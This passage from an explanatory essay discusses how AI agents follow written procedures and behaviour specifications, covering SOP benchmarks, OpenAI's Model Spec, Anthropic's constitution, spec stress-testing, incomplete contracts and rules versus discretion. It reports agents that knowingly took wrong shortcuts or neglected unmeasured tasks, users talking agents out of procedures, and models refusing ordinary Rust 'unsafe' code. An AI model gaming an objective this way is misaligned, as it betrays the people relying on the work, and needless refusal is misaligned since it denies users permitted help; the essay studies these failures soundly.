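Companies already have written procedures for much of their work, so they could give these to agents instead of waiting for the agents to ask questions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents with full instructions kept to the constraints far more often, which suggests that this can help a great deal, provided the agents follow the procedures they are given.

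*SOP-Bench* (2025) tests this with more than 1,800 tasks based on procedures from ten industries. In its first version, agents that simply called software tools completed 27% of the tasks on average, while those that alternated between written reasoning and actions completed 48%. When agents had many more tools than a procedure needed, they chose wrong ones almost every time.

A benchmark with nearly the same name, SOPBench, by Zekun Li and colleagues (2025), covers customer service. Several of the strongest models of the time passed between 30% and 50% of its tests, though some models trained to reason at length did better. Users could easily persuade agents to ignore the procedures. In *SOP-Maze* (2025), Jiaming Wang and colleagues report that models following procedures from real businesses took the wrong branch, misunderstood what people said in conversation, or made mistakes with times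 and sums.

All three benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher. But long procedures require very high reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish a 30-step procedure without a mistake only about 55% of the time. As with surgical checklists, listing every check achieves little if the agent doesn't do the checks.

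The agent also needs the right document. According to *SOPRAG* (2026), most earlier work used procedures to guide or control agents but did not address how an agent should find the right one in a large collection. Even the right procedure may not cover the case, as Xerox's technicians often found with their repair manual.

### Detailed rules or good judgement

AI companies also write general guidelines for their models' behavior, which apply when a user's instructions leave something open. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Some of OpenAI's own rules apply whatever anyone else requests, while developers and users can change many of the defaults. Many of the rules come with sample conversations. The December 2025 version also covers agents, which should stay within an agreed scope, consider side effects and know when to pause for approval.

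Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic mostly explains what it wants and why, in the hope that Claude will work out what to do in cases nobody foresaw. The constitution also includes seven absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. On long tasks, Claude should try to avoid keeping people waiting, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse. But it should take special care before doing anything destructive, because that is when waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

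The two documents have much in common, since the Model Spec often calls for judgement and the constitution contains some strict rules. They differ mainly in how much they leave for the model to decide.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such documents settle hard cases. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers put the requests to twelve models and measured how much the answers differed. They reasoned that if models trained on the same document disagree, the document may be unclear.

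They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. In a random sample of the requests, all five models broke the Spec or were borderline in 1.1% of cases. The figure was 5.1% for requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases revealed contradictions in the Spec. For example, if a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses, helping may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions.

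Other cases revealed gaps in the Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun at home. Some also suggested safer forms of protection, while others only refused. Both responses complied with the Spec, although the first is clearly more useful.

The requests were designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into such problems. A failure by all five models could also come from their training rather than the document. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the January 2026 constitution didn't exist at the time of the study, so the study can't show which approach works better.

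### How people complete a contract

Employers and customers dealt with incomplete instructions long before software agents existed. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every possible situation, and in practice all contracts are incomplete. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A complete contract for a model would have to specify the right reward for every possible response to every possible input, which nobody could do.

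Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, ask why incomplete contracts work as well as they do between people. They compare a robot and a human worker who each have to carry boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and neither the robot's reward nor the worker's contract covers it. The robot knocks it over, but the worker walks round it because she knows people expect workers not to break things and her employer could hold her responsible if she did.

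Courts and customs add a great deal to a contract's written terms. Smith's contract for a refrigerator didn't exclude one that throws projectiles at whoever opens the door. But in many countries, a business that sells goods must make sure they are fit for ordinary use, whether or not the contract mentions it. Manufacturers know that the buyer of such a refrigerator would win in court.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measured tasks can make things worse, because they draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage may work better. If the park paid its gardeners for each hour of mowing, they would neglect the trees, just as the software agent did.

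Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can connect an incomplete instruction with these outside norms, as people do. But the agents Prasad and colleagues tested often recognised a shortcut as wrong and took it anyway, so knowing the norms isn't enough. The worker who walks round the vase also knows they could lose their job. A court can't usefully fine an agent, so the consequences have to fall on somebody who can change it or switch it off, such as its developer or the company that uses it.

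Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots tell customers.

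But court cases are slow, and few people will sue over a cancelled gym booking. For small disputes, a company could keep a log of what its agents do, give people a way to complain, and appoint somebody to decide the cases. If it published the decisions with reasons, developers could use them to train agents, much as lawyers use earlier judgments. Before anyone complains, the company could also use Zhang and colleagues' method to help find questions that need a decision.

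### The case against wide discretion

An agent with good judgement can deal with cases its instructions don't cover, but its behaviour may be harder to predict. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

Suppose an agent runs out of disk space. If its instructions forbid it to delete files it didn't create, a simple program can check its log for violations. If they allow "reasonable" deletions, somebody has to judge each one, and reviewers may disagree. The three AI models that judged compliance for Zhang and colleagues all had the complete Model Spec but still disagreed fairly often. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the responses and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. The two agreed on 67.5% of responses, but flagging responses at random at those rates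 would have produced agreement on about half.

Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model provided it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting these well-established theories violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy, while o3 judged the response acceptable because it contained nothing false. Human reviewers might well disagree in the same way. A company that wanted its agent to pass an audit could choose the more lenient judge.

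Discretion may also lie with unnamed people. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its review of such tests that when principles conflict or leave something open, annotators and training algorithms have to select the preferred answers. The resulting model may behave quite consistently, but outsiders can't find the reason in the company's published document.

Detailed rules don't remove this problem, since the Model Spec is detailed and the judges still disagreed about it. Rigid rules also cause mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that some models refused to write code using "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, apparently because the word sounded dangerous.

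Strict rules make the most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when other people rely on the agent to behave in a particular way, as the F-15 pilots relied on the helicopter crews. Otherwise, an agent can reasonably have more freedom. For example, an agent might be allowed to use its own judgment about rescheduling meetings, but not to delete files it didn't create. It will sometimes have to stop work because another program has filled the disk with unneeded files, but its owner can delete them in a minute.
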